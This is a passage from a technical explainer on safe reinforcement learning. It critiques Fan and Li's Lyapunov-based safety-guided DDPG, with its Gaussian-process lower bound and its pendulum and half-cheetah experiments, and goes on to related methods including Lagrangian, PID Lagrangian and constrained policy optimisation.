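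Chow and colleagues construct L by adding an allowance to each step's cost under the baseline policy, so that the allowances add up to the spare budget. Suppose the baseline policy has an expected cost of 2, the budget is 5, and a run lasts 30 steps on average. Dividing the spare 3 equally gives an allowance of 0.1 per step. In each state, the new policy may then choose actions that raise the expected cost, as measured with L, by up to 0.1 over the baseline's choice. The new policy becomes the next baseline, and the agent recomputes L. If the calculations are exact, every policy in this sequence stays within the budget.

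Neural networks make the calculations approximate. Chow and colleagues tested neural-network versions in a 25 × 25 grid world with obstacles, starting from random policies, which do not meet the method's assumption. Once an agent had found a safe policy, its later policies stayed safe. These algorithms choose among a finite list of actions, and *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) notes that they are not straightforward to apply to continuous actions.

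### Predicted cost as the candidate

Fan and Li wanted a method for continuous actions that needed neither a model of the environment nor a hand-designed V. Their candidate for V is the predicted accumulated cost, Q_C(s, a), which a cost critic supplies without extra design work. If the safety cost is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, so is the accumulated cost. Berkenkamp and colleagues had already used a predicted cost as V in their pendulum experiment.

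The choice restricts how the designer can write the cost. On the half-cheetah, Fan and Li's cost is the square of the body's rotation rate, so it is zero even when the robot is lying still on its back after a fall. The accumulated cost from that state can also be zero, so a low value does not always mean that the robot is in a safe state.

The target for the Guard Network, their cost critic, has no discount factor:

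y = c + Q_C(s′, π(s′)).

But Fan and Li also leave the discount out of their formula for the reward critic, although they define the return as discounted, so their program may have discounted both.

After each step, the agent evaluates the network before and after and records the drop in predicted cost,

ĝ(s, a) = Q_C(s, a) − Q_C(s′, π(s′)).

If the predicted cost falls from 12 to 9, the drop is 3. Fan and Li regard exploration as safe if the true drop, g, is never negative. This is weaker than the strict inequality in the definition of a Lyapunov function, because it allows the predicted cost to stay level forever.

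The agent can measure a drop in the Lyapunov function only after it has acted and observed the next state. To judge an action beforehand, it has to use earlier measurements to predict the drop.

### From measured drops to a lower bound

For this prediction, Fan and Li use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. The model predicts similar drops for similar inputs, where each input z is a state and an action together. A kernel k(z, z′) measures how similar two inputs are. A common kernel is exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the length ℓ.

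Given n measured drops y, the predicted mean and variance at z are

m(z) = k(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

sd(z)² = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(z),

where k(z) lists the similarities between z and the measured inputs, K holds the similarities among the measured inputs, I is the identity matrix, and σ is the size of the measurement noise. Suppose the agent has measured a single drop of 2, with σ = 0.5. For a new action with similarity 0.95 to the measured one, the predicted drop is 1.52 with a standard deviation of 0.53. At similarity 0.5 the prediction is 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.89.

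The agent judges an action by the lower bound

l(z) = m(z) − β sd(z).

With β = 2, the lower bound is 0.47 for the first action and −0.99 for the second, so only the first passes the test l(z) ≥ 0. The second fails because the agent knows too little about it, even though its predicted drop is positive.

To claim that the true drop is above this bound, Fan and Li make two assumptions:

1. The function g is smooth enough for the kernel, in the sense that its norm ‖g‖ is bounded. (This norm measures how sharply a function varies, relative to the kernel.)
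2. Valid measurements differ from g only by σ-sub-Gaussian noise, meaning random error that averages zero and has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Errors that average zero and never exceed σ in size are one example.

They then apply a lemma from Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*. If ‖g‖² ≤ B and

βₙ = √B + 4σ √( Iₙ₋₁ + 1 + ln(2/δ) ),

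then with probability at least 1 − δ,

| g(z) − mₙ₋₁(z) | ≤ βₙ sdₙ₋₁(z)  for all n ≥ 1.

Here mₙ₋₁ and sdₙ₋₁ come from the first n − 1 measurements, and Iₙ₋₁ is the most information that n − 1 noisy measurements could give about g. The formula can require wide margins. For example, β is about 8.7 when B = 1, σ = 0.5, I = 10 and δ = 0.05. Fan and Li set β to 2 on the pendulum to save computation. Berkenkamp and colleagues also used 2 in their experiment and pointed out that their guarantee then applies to each state separately rather than to all states at once. On the half-cheetah, Fan and Li estimated B from the measured drops. Such an estimate can be too low because g may vary more sharply between the measured points.

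To satisfy the second assumption, Fan and Li keep a measured drop only if it is within σ of the step's cost c or within σ of −c. With c = 3 and σ = 0.5, the agent keeps drops between 2.5 and 3.5 and drops between −3.5 and −2.5. Fan and Li also describe a rule, missing from their pseudocode, that excludes drops within σ of zero, because too many of these would make the agent overcautious. Together, the two rules discard every drop from a zero-cost step, because the filter keeps only drops within σ of zero and the second rule excludes them.

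For complex tasks, Fan and Li start the Gaussian process with data from one safe trajectory, leaving out any steps whose cost exceeds a threshold. The Guard Network is still untrained, so they use each step's cost as its measured drop. After every training iteration, the agent adds new measurements and refits the kernel's settings, such as ℓ, to make the stored drops as probable as possible. Fan and Li intended these online updates to correct for the network's poor early estimates.

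The dataset can't grow indefinitely, because the time needed for the matrix inversion rises with the cube of its size. When there are too many points, Fan and Li propose to remove the one that the others predict best. Its score is

φ(zᵢ) = k(zᵢ, zᵢ) − kᵢᵀ K₋ᵢ⁻¹ kᵢ,

the variance that remains at zᵢ when the model knows the values at all the other points. (K₋ᵢ holds the similarities among those other points, and kᵢ their similarities to zᵢ.) Suppose two of three points have similarity 0.9 to each other and the third is unlike either. The similar points each score 0.19 and the isolated one scores 1, so the agent should remove one of the similar pair.

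The pseudocode does the opposite. It removes the point with the lowest diagonal entry of K⁻¹, but these entries equal 1/φ, so that point has the highest φ. In the example the entries are 5.3, 5.3 and 1, so the agent would remove the isolated point, the only one with information about its part of the space. If Fan and Li's program followed the pseudocode, it tended to keep duplicates.

### A test that every policy passes

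If the critic is exact and undiscounted, and the environment is deterministic, then Q_C(s, a) = c + Q_C(s′, π(s′)). Subtracting the second prediction from both sides gives

g(s, a) = c.

The drop in predicted cost equals the cost c that the agent has just incurred. Since costs are never negative, the test g ≥ 0 holds for every action under every policy whose accumulated cost is finite. A policy that drives a robot into a wall therefore passes the test, and so does one that steers around the wall. In a random environment, individual drops vary, but they still average c.

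Fan and Li's procedure reflects this equation, since they use costs as the first measured drops and keep later drops only if they are near ±c. But they do not discuss what the equation implies for the test. If g equals c, the lower bound is high for familiar, high-cost actions. In the earlier example, an action with similarity 0.95 to a measured drop of 2 had a lower bound of 0.47. If the measured drop had been 0.6, meaning a lower-cost step, the lower bound would have been −0.60 and the action would have failed the test.

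The tests in the two earlier methods can fail because the Lyapunov function does not come from the behaviour being tested. Berkenkamp and colleagues compute V from the current model and require it to decrease for every system within the model's error bars. Chow and colleagues compute L from the old policy and test the new one. Fan and Li use their Guard Network to estimate the current policy's accumulated cost in the real environment, then test the same policy there.

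The test also cannot show that the accumulated cost is finite. A finite total would be useful evidence because it would limit the time spent away from the target. If every step away from the target costs at least 0.1 and the total is 50, the agent can spend at most 500 steps away. But a neural network outputs a finite number even when the true total is infinite. One of Fan and Li's demonstration runs on the half-cheetah had an accumulated cost of 141. Over 1,000 steps, this is about 0.14 per step, and a robot that kept running like this would have no finite total. An undiscounted critic that ignored the time limit would then have no correct value to converge to.

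### What discounting changes

With a discount factor γ, the exact critic satisfies Q_C(s, a) = c + γC′, where C′ is the predicted cost after the step. The drop is then

g = c − (1 − γ) C′.

*Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent formula, which reduces to g = c at γ = 1. With γ = 0.99 and C′ = 50, the drop is negative whenever the step's cost is below 0.5.

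The test can now fail. The quantity (1 − γ)C′ is a weighted average of future costs, with more weight on the near future, and the test fails when the present step's cost is below that average. The table shows the test applied to the corridor from the discussion of the cost critic, where the first four steps have zero cost and the fifth is a violation with cost 1. The third column shows the drops after one learning pass, when the critic has learned only about the fifth step.

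| Step | Cost | Undiscounted, after one pass | Undiscounted, exact | γ = 0.9, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.07 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.09 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The exact discounted critic produces a warning on each of the four steps towards the violation, which is useful because the agent could still turn back. At the violation, however, the drop is strongly positive.

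The same weakness appears when the agent compares two actions. With γ = 0.99, an action that costs 0.1 and leads to a predicted cost of 50 has a drop of −0.4 and fails. An action that costs 2 and leads to a predicted cost of 100 has a drop of 1 and passes, although it costs more both now and later. The test detects whether costs are about to rise, but it doesn't identify the action with the lower total cost. Comparing the critic's predictions, Q_C(s, a), would do that directly.

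Westenbroek and colleagues show that a discounted value function is a Lyapunov function if the predicted cost in every state is less than 1/(1 − γ) times the immediate cost of being in that state. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 100 times the immediate cost. A cost that is nonzero only at violations cannot meet this condition, because the immediate cost is zero in most states, even when a violation lies ahead.

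de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, studied linear systems with quadratic costs, where they could calculate stability exactly. In one example, the optimal policy is unstable for γ between 0.02 and 0.12 and stable for all other values. But the predicted cost falls at every step only if γ is at least 0.97. At γ = 0.5, for instance, the policy is stable and the stepwise test fails. An agent that insisted on a falling prediction would reject this policy.

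*Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) loosens the test in two ways. It adds a learned correction to the predicted cost and requires the sum to fall only on a weighted average over several steps. In a one-dimensional example, the optimal policy is stable for every γ above 1/3. An earlier method, which also added a correction but required a fall at every step, could certify the policy only for γ above 0.81. Averaging over two steps lowered this threshold to 0.62, and longer averages brought it closer to 1/3. Long and colleagues also certified neural-network policies on standard control benchmarks, but only after training, so the certificate does not protect an agent that is still exploring.

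In random systems, repeated disturbances may prevent the state from settling. *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) proves a weaker property called recurrence, in which the state keeps returning to a neighbourhood of the target. The discount factor determines how small this neighbourhood can be.

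Other methods require the designer to supply a Lyapunov function, which Fan and Li wanted to avoid. Westenbroek and colleagues add the change in an approximate Lyapunov function to the cost, so that a policy trained with a smaller γ can still be stable. They used this to fine-tune a four-legged robot with five minutes of real-world data. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a penalty to the cost of a step whenever the supplied function doesn't decrease fast enough.

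### Critic errors and a changing policy

A learned critic is never exact, so the measured drops differ from c even without discounting. Let e be the difference between the critic's target and its prediction, e = c + Q_C(s′, π(s′)) − Q_C(s, a). Then

ĝ(s, a) = c − e.

The measured drop is negative when the target exceeds the prediction by more than c. In the third column of the table, this happens at the fourth step of the corridor, where the predicted cost jumps from 0 to 1. The jump is a real warning, and it disappears once the critic has learned the rest of the corridor.

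The filter would usually discard this warning. The fourth step has a cost of 0, so the filter keeps a drop of −1 only if σ is at least 1. More generally, it keeps measurements for which e is close to 0 or to 2c. If c is larger than σ, the only negative drops it keeps are those near −c, where the critic's target and prediction differ by about 2c. Fan and Li do not explain why such a drop should count as valid. If c = 3 and the true drop is 3, a measured drop of −3 is wrong by 6. With σ = 0.5, this is 12 times the error the filter is meant to allow.

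The errors are also unlikely to be zero-mean random noise. Some of them cancel, since a critic that is 5 too low both before and after the step still gives the right drop. But if the critic is too low only in the later state, the measured drop is too large, and measuring it again with the same network gives the same wrong value. The Gaussian process would treat each repeat as independent evidence, so its uncertainty would shrink around the wrong value.

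The lemma also requires g to be a fixed function, but g can change when the agent updates its policy. Suppose that γ = 0.99, a step has a cost of 0.3, and the predicted cost after it is 50. The drop is −0.2. If the agent later learns to recover from that state and the predicted cost falls to 10, the true drop becomes +0.2, but the old measurement may still be in the dataset. Fan and Li argue that online updates preserve the guarantee because the bound depends only on the data currently stored, but this requires all the stored data to describe the same function. The data would meet this requirement without discounting and with an exact critic, since g would equal c under every policy, but then the Gaussian process would only be learning a cost formula that the designer had already written.

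Refitting is a further problem because Chowdhury and Gopalan assume that the kernel and the bound on ‖g‖ are known beforehand, whereas Fan and Li change the kernel after every iteration to fit the data. The lemma therefore does not support the "provable stability certificates" claimed in their abstract. The lower bound can still make the agent more cautious, because its uncertainty term penalises unfamiliar actions. This caution could reduce the number of falls, even though the drop itself is weak evidence of safety.

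## Safety-guided DDPG and its experiments

Fan and Li developed, in three stages, a rule for choosing actions that uses both the reward critic's estimate Q and the lower bound l on the drop in predicted cost. They built the rule into DDPG and tested the result on a simulated pendulum and on the half-cheetah.

### From a constraint to a score

The first stage is a constrained choice:

π(s) = argmax over a of Q(s, a), subject to l(s, a) ≥ 0.

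Among the actions that pass the test, the agent takes the one with the highest predicted return. Fan and Li say they can't solve this problem directly, because l depends on the Gaussian process and on a β that changes with the data. They don't mention another difficulty, which arises in states far from all the Gaussian process's data. With the common kernel, the process predicts a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 there, so l is −β for every action. No action then passes, and the constraint doesn't specify what the agent should do.

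In the second stage, the constraint becomes part of the score:

π(s) = argmax over a of Q(s, a) + M · l(s, a).

M is a positive number, which Fan and Li want large enough to force the agent to choose actions with l ≥ 0. The final form replaces the middle term and adds another:

π(s) = argmax over a of Q(s, a) − M · max(0, −l(s, a)) + exp(−l(s, a)²).

The max term is a hinge that is zero when l is positive and subtracts M times the shortfall when l is negative. The exponential is a bonus that peaks at 1 when l is zero and falls to 0.37 at l = ±1 and 0.02 at l = ±2.

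The table compares the two scores for three made-up actions, with M = 10 and β = 2.

| Action | Q | Mean drop | Standard deviation | l | Q + M·l | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 7 | 5.96 |
| B | 6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.78 |
| C | 3 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 21 | 3.04 |

The original constraint and the final score both select A, which has the higher Q of the two actions that satisfy the constraint. B has a higher predicted reward, but the agent has too little information about it, so the hinge term subtracts 5 from its score.

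The second form selects C, and no value of M would make it select A, because A beats B only if M is above 1.43 and beats C only if M is below 1.25. Q + M·l keeps increasing with l even after an action has passed the test. If the critic were exact and undiscounted, the drop in predicted cost would equal the cost of the step, so C would cost 2.0 and A only 0.4, and the agent would choose C because it cost more.

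The hinge removes this incentive for actions that pass, since they all have a penalty of zero, but not for actions that fail. Suppose two actions are equally unfamiliar, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and their predicted drops are 0.3 and 0.8. The first has l = −0.5 and loses 5 points, while the second has l = 0 and loses nothing, even though, with an exact critic, the second incurs more safety cost.

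### Does the bonus favour informative actions?

Fan and Li added the exponential term because they wanted the agent to explore as well as stay safe. They state exploration as a separate problem, in which the agent looks for the action with the largest standard deviation among those with l ≥ 0. Measuring the drop at that action would give the Gaussian process the most information. If several actions have the same mean m, the most uncertain one that still satisfies l ≥ 0 has a standard deviation of m/β, which makes l zero. This is presumably why they reward values of l near zero.

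But l is also zero when the mean and the uncertainty are both small. With β = 2, an action with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01 has l = 0 and gets the full bonus, although the agent has almost nothing to learn from it. An action with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4 gets the same bonus. An action with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 is more informative than either and passes the test comfortably, but its l is 1, so its bonus is only 0.37. The term therefore does not measure how informative an action is. Adding a multiple of the standard deviation for actions that pass the test would have been closer to the stated aim.

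With an exact critic, the exploration bonus would instead act as a mild preference for low-cost actions, which would be rather useful. A familiar action with a cost near zero would have an l near zero and receive the full bonus, while a familiar action with a cost of 2 would receive almost none.

The preference would be very weak on the half-cheetah. A return of about 5,000 over 1,000 steps is 5 per step, so the largest possible bonus is about a fifth of one step's reward. It could affect the choice between actions with nearly equal predicted returns, but few other choices. The penalty has no such limit, and its effect depends on M, which Fan and Li do not report.

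### The training loop

In each iteration the agent runs its policy for one trajectory and collects the measured drops that pass the filter. After the run it updates the reward critic and the Guard Network, then the Gaussian process's dataset, and finally the policy.

The agent never searches over actions for the one with the highest score. It adjusts the policy's weights θ along DDPG's usual gradient, with the final score F(s, a) in place of Q:

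∇θ J = E[ ∇ₐ F(s, a) ∇θ π(s) ], evaluated at a = π(s).

When l is negative, the penalty adds M(∇ₐ m − β ∇ₐ sd) to the first factor. This pushes the action towards larger predicted drops and towards stored actions, where the uncertainty is lower.

The safety term therefore affects the policy only between runs. If the policy's next action has a very negative l, the agent still takes it, and only a later update makes such actions less likely. This protection is much weaker than a filter that checks each action before the agent takes it.

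The gradient is also weakest far from the stored points, where the agent has the least information. At a distance of five length scales from the nearest stored point, the common kernel gives a similarity of about 0.000004, so a small change to the action barely affects the mean or the standard deviation. The penalty is at its full value of Mβ there, but it is too flat to guide changes to the policy.

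In the pseudocode, the agent executes the policy's output directly, without DDPG's usual exploration noise. Fan and Li say that their settings are similar to those of Lillicrap and colleagues, who used noise. If Fan and Li used it too, they added it to the actions of a policy that the safety term had already shaped, and nothing limited where the noisy actions could move the robot.

### The pendulum

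The first task was to swing a pendulum up and balance it. The state consisted of an angle and an angular velocity, the action was a torque between −2 and 2, and each run lasted 200 steps. A run counted as a catastrophe if the pendulum passed through the vertically downward position. The Gaussian process started without a safe trajectory and used β fixed at 2.

Fan and Li report that the safety-guided agent had no catastrophes during training. It reached the baseline average return of −244.9 after about 40,000 steps (200 runs), whereas plain DDPG took 500,000 steps (2,500 runs).

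On this task the safety cost was a weighted sum of the squared angle, velocity and torque, and the reward was its negative. This cost suits the theory because it is zero only when the pendulum is upright and still. But maximising the return was then the same as minimising the accumulated safety cost, so plain DDPG already had the safety objective, and the experiment can't show how the method trades reward against safety. Any advantage the guided agent had came from how it used the signal, possibly because the Gaussian process made it more cautious about unfamiliar actions.

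The absence of catastrophes is puzzling. Fan and Li point out that the torque is too weak to lift the pendulum directly. From a low starting point, the agent has to swing it from side to side to build up speed, and every swing goes through the bottom. Yet they also say that each run began in a random state. They do not explain this, but perhaps they counted only falls that happened after the pendulum had reached the top, or perhaps the random starts were all close to it.

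### The half-cheetah

The half-cheetah was the more serious test because its reward and cost were different. The reward was forward speed minus 0.1 times the squared size of the action, and the cost was the squared rotation rate of the body. A run counted as a catastrophe if the robot fell. The Gaussian process took 23 numbers as input, 17 for the state and 6 for the action. It held at most 2,000 points, and Fan and Li filled half of that capacity at the start with a single safe trajectory of 1,000 steps. They also put this trajectory into plain DDPG's replay buffer to make the comparison fair.

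The guided agent reached the baseline return of 4976.8 after about 50,000 steps, while plain DDPG took 700,000. The guided agent also fell less often over the same number of steps. The Gaussian process makes each step slower to compute, but when Fan and Li plotted the results against elapsed time, the guided agent still had higher returns and fewer falls.

Fan and Li also compared an agent whose Gaussian process was frozen after initialisation with one whose Gaussian process kept updating. The two performed similarly at first. Later, the frozen agent's reward dropped and it fell more often, while the other agent continued to improve. Fan and Li attribute this to inaccuracies in the fixed estimates, which is plausible because a model built from one trajectory provides little information about states that only a faster policy reaches.

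The experiment supports updating the model, but it doesn't show which part of the update helped. The online version had newer measurements, up to twice as many points and refitted kernel settings, and any of these could explain the difference. The experiment also doesn't show whether the measured drops matter. Since these drops should be close to the step's cost, an agent whose Gaussian process learned that cost directly, without a Guard Network, would have been a useful comparison.

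### How much the first trajectory explains

In an appendix, Fan and Li compare two initial trajectories over seven runs, one with a return of 2438.00 and an accumulated cost of 64.95, the other with a return of 4985.20 and an accumulated cost of 141.30. They report that training was safe with both, but the better trajectory led to policies that were closer to the optimum and varied less between runs.

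The better trajectory already had a higher return than the baseline, so an agent that learned to copy it would match the policy that plain DDPG needed 700,000 steps to find. Fan and Li don't say which of the two trajectories they used in the main comparison, or where either came from. If the better one came from a trained policy, training that policy took additional steps, and probably falls, that the figure of 50,000 doesn't include.

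Plain DDPG had the same trajectory, so the head start can't be the whole explanation. But the two agents used the trajectory very differently. After 50,000 steps of training, the 1,000 demonstrated steps make up about 2 percent of a replay buffer that keeps everything. The Gaussian process had no other data at first, and every policy update depended on those steps.

The size of β could have made this dependence strong. The first measured drops were the step costs of the initial run, which average 0.14 in the better trajectory. With β = 8.7, as in the earlier example, a standard deviation of only 0.1 gives l = 0.14 − 0.87 = −0.73, so even a very familiar action fails the test. When nearly every action fails, the penalty is active almost everywhere, and the policy can reduce it most easily by staying close to stored states and actions. The method would then work largely by imitation, which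 could well prevent falls because the demonstrated run was safe, but which wouldn't need a Lyapunov function.

Fan and Li similarly describe their results as in line with work that speeds up learning with a small number of demonstrations. They did not test their agent against any of those methods, so it is unknown how much the safety estimate added to the benefit of the demonstration. The result with the poorer trajectory is some evidence that the estimate helped, because copying a run with a return of 2438.00 would not by itself produce a fast runner.

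The printed formula for β on this task also has a problem. It estimates ‖g‖² from the measured drops y and the similarity matrix K as yᵀKy, but the standard estimate is yᵀK⁻¹y, the squared norm of the smoothest function that passes through the measurements. Suppose two points have a similarity of 0.9. If both drops are 1, the standard estimate is 1.05 and the printed formula gives 3.8. If the drops are 1 and −1, the function has to change steeply between the points, so the standard estimate rises to 20, but the printed formula gives only 0.2. If the program used this formula, it narrowed the margins when the function was steep, which is when they needed to be wider.

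### Missing rivals and too few runs

Plain DDPG was the only baseline in both tasks, and on the half-cheetah it received no signal that rotation was undesirable. An agent with a safety signal should fall less than one without it. It would be more useful to compare against another agent with the same signal, such as DDPG with the cost subtracted from its reward.

Fan and Li could have compared their method with stronger baselines. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, which appeared about two months before their paper, also used DDPG on a half-cheetah, with a speed limit as the safety requirement. Its experiments included plain DDPG and a Lagrangian version whose initial penalty weight was tuned by grid search. In curves averaged over ten runs, plain DDPG broke the limit, the Lagrangian version hovered around it, and the Lyapunov-based agents soon settled below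 it. These results can't be compared directly with Fan and Li's, which concern falling rather than speeding, but they show that a penalised DDPG was a practical baseline at the time.

The plain DDPG baseline was fair. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports an average return of 5037 for DDPG on the half-cheetah, with an interval from 3664 to 6574, so Fan and Li's 4976.8 is an ordinary result and does not suggest a badly tuned baseline.

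That interval is wide, which is a reason to want many runs. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) found that two averages of five runs each could differ markedly on the half-cheetah when only the random seeds changed. *GEP-PG* (2018) found that 20 runs were enough to counter this effect for DDPG. Fan and Li report the number of runs only for the comparison of initial trajectories, which used seven. Random seeds are unlikely to explain a fourteenfold difference in training time, but they could explain smaller differences, such as the one between the two initial trajectories.

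The evidence on falls is harder to judge than the evidence on learning speed. Fan and Li show the number of falls only as curves and don't say how the program decided that the robot had fallen, so readers can't tell exactly what the curves count. Later work on the same robot is more explicit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) counts a fall when the height of a chosen body part leaves the range from 0.4 to 1. *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes* (2024) requires the torso's height coordinate to stay at or above −0.3, and trains both PPO-Lagrangian and an unconstrained agent on the task.

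### Replication and a later relative

Fan and Li presented the method at a workshop on safe machine learning at the ICLR conference in May 2019. Their short paper omits much of what a replication would need. Besides M, it gives no values for the noise bound σ or the probability δ, and it doesn't name the kernel. No public code or independent replication seems to have appeared since, so the results should count as one group's report on two simulated tasks.

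Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Almost surely safe exploration and exploitation for deep reinforcement learning*, later applied the same kind of lower bound to a more suitable quantity, the safety value of a state. They assume that the environment reports this value, such as the distance to an obstacle, for each state the agent visits. A state is safe if its value is above a threshold. The Gaussian process learns the safety value, which doesn't depend on the policy, so old measurements remain valid when the policy changes, unlike those in Fan and Li's method.

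Lin and colleagues also use the bound to interrupt the agent. The program samples points around the current state, out to a radius that covers every state the agent could reach in one step. If the lower bound is above the threshold at every sampled point, the agent may continue. Otherwise the run ends and a recovery policy, which they assume is available, returns the agent to the start.

The experiments compared the new method with ordinary PPO, CPO and two other constrained algorithms on four simulated tasks, with ten runs each. In one task, a point had to reach a target without crossing an unsafe area. The three constrained algorithms settled at about two unsafe steps per run, while the new method stayed close to zero throughout training. On a map where only unsafe ground connected the start to the target, the new method's agent stayed on the safe side and never reached the target, which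 is the correct behaviour.

These tasks had very small state spaces. In the simplest, the state was a position in the plane, and the agent could check its surroundings with a modest number of samples. The half-cheetah's 17 dimensions would require far too many samples, a problem shared by the grid of Berkenkamp and colleagues. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that Gaussian processes need steeply more computing time and memory as the number of dimensions grows. They suggest using deep Gaussian processes, which stack several models in layers, for larger problems, but note that these would have no theoretical guarantee.

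## Using accumulated cost to update the policy

An agent that can predict accumulated cost still has to decide how much reward to give up to lower it. Fan and Li used a fixed weight, M, to set this tradeoff. A good fixed weight can be hard to find, as Achiam, Held and colleagues showed in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalized it for leaving a narrower safe area. With a weight of 1 on the cost, the robot earned reward but incurred a very high safety cost. With a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. The main alternatives are to adjust the weight during training and to limit how much cost a single update may add.

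### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method adjusts the weight, which is the Lagrange multiplier λ. The agent's objective is

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ ( J(π) − d ),

where R(π) is the policy's expected return, J(π) its expected accumulated cost and d the budget. The agent alternates between two updates. It changes the policy to raise L while λ stays fixed, and then it changes λ:

λ ← max( 0, λ + k ( J(π) − d ) ).

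The step size k sets how fast λ rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.

In the earlier example, the short route past the ledge has a return of 6 and an expected cost of 0.2, and the long route has a return of 2 and no cost. With the penalty, the short route is worth 6 − 0.2λ and the long route is still worth 2, so the agent prefers the short route when λ is below 20 and the long route when λ is above 20. At λ = 20, L is the same however often the agent takes each route. But if the budget is 0.1, λ stays at 20 only when the expected cost is exactly 0.1, so the agent has to take each route half the time. This gives a return of 4, the best possible within the budget.

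The agent may never settle there. Let p be the probability of the short route, and suppose the agent starts with p = 1 and λ = 0. Each update changes λ using k = 20, then moves p up the gradient of L by 0.05 × (4 − 0.2λ), keeping p between 0 and 1.

| Update | λ | p | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 18 | 30.0 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| 25 | 21.4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
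| 34 | 10.0 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 41 | 19.3 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

After update 41 the cycle starts again. The cost cycles because λ is a running total of past excesses. λ grows while the cost is above the budget, so it peaks only when the cost has fallen back to the budget. By then λ is 10 too high, and the policy keeps getting more cautious until it never takes the short route. The average cost over a cycle is close to the budget, but about half of the policies in the cycle exceed it.

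Nothing damps the cycle in this example, because return and cost both change in proportion to p. Many real problems have some damping, but often too little. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) found oscillations or a slow-settling overshoot in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried. They also point out that proofs of convergence assume λ changes more slowly than the policy, so training can go through many over-budget policies before the penalty takes full effect. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns readers not to confuse the method with a hard safety filter.

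The running total does have the advantage that λ responds to the costs the agent has measured, while the policy update relies on a cost critic that tends to underestimate them. If the critic's predictions were all half the true values, λ would settle at twice its usual level and the policy would end up the same. However, λ cannot correct a critic that underestimates costs in some states more than others, because the same λ applies to every state.

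### Damping the multiplier

Engineers know the Lagrangian rule for λ as integral control, and they seldom use integral control alone. A PID controller adds a proportional term, which responds to the present error, and a derivative term, which responds to the error's rate of change. Stooke and colleagues applied this to λ:

λ = max( 0, K_P e + K_I S + K_D r ).

Here e is the current excess J(π) − d, S is the running total of past excesses (never allowed below zero), and r is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The K's are constants that the designer chooses. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian method.

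The proportional term shrinks as soon as the cost falls, so λ starts to fall before the policy overcorrects too far. If K_P is 100 in the two-route example and everything else stays the same, p falls to 0.43 instead of 0 and is back at 0.50 by update 34. The first period over budget is only one update shorter, at 16 instead of 17, but the large swings do not return. The derivative term acts earlier because it increases λ whenever the cost is rising, even if the policy is still within budget.

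A larger step size also shrinks the oscillations, but on a task with a four-legged robot, Stooke and colleagues found that a very large step size made λ jump between extremes, and the robot earned less reward. Moderate integral control with a proportional term kept the cost steady and the return high. The proportional term also lowered the total excess cost over training, averaged over four runs per setting, in all four environments and over a wide range of step sizes. In a separate test, the derivative term removed the overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit.

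The right λ also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but multiplies the required λ by 10, so a controller tuned for the old rewards reacts too slowly. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. On one task, learning then looked nearly identical when the rewards were ten times larger or smaller.

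*Saute RL* (2022), however, reports no significant difference between PID Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, which uses the ordinary rule for λ, even after considerable tuning.

### Limiting each update

Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which checks the budget before it changes the policy. CPO estimates the cost of each candidate policy from the current policy's data, because measuring it directly would mean running every candidate. It considers only candidates close enough to the current policy for the estimate to be reliable.

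The estimate uses the cost advantage A_C(s, a), which is the predicted cost of an action minus the average predicted cost of the policy's actions in that state. The reward advantage A(s, a) is the same quantity for return. If π_k is the current policy, CPO looks for the new policy π that solves

maximise E[ A(s, a) ]

subject to J(π_k) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and D(π, π_k) ≤ δ.

The states in these averages come from the current policy and the actions from the new one. D is the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how differently the two policies choose their actions. The set of policies with D ≤ δ is the trust region.

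A neural network has too many weights for an exact solution. For a small change x in the weights, CPO treats reward and cost as straight lines and the divergence as a quadratic:

maximise gᵀx subject to J(π_k) − d + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ.

The vectors g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, and the matrix H describes how quickly the policy's behaviour changes as its weights change. After solving this simpler problem, CPO shrinks the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the original conditions.

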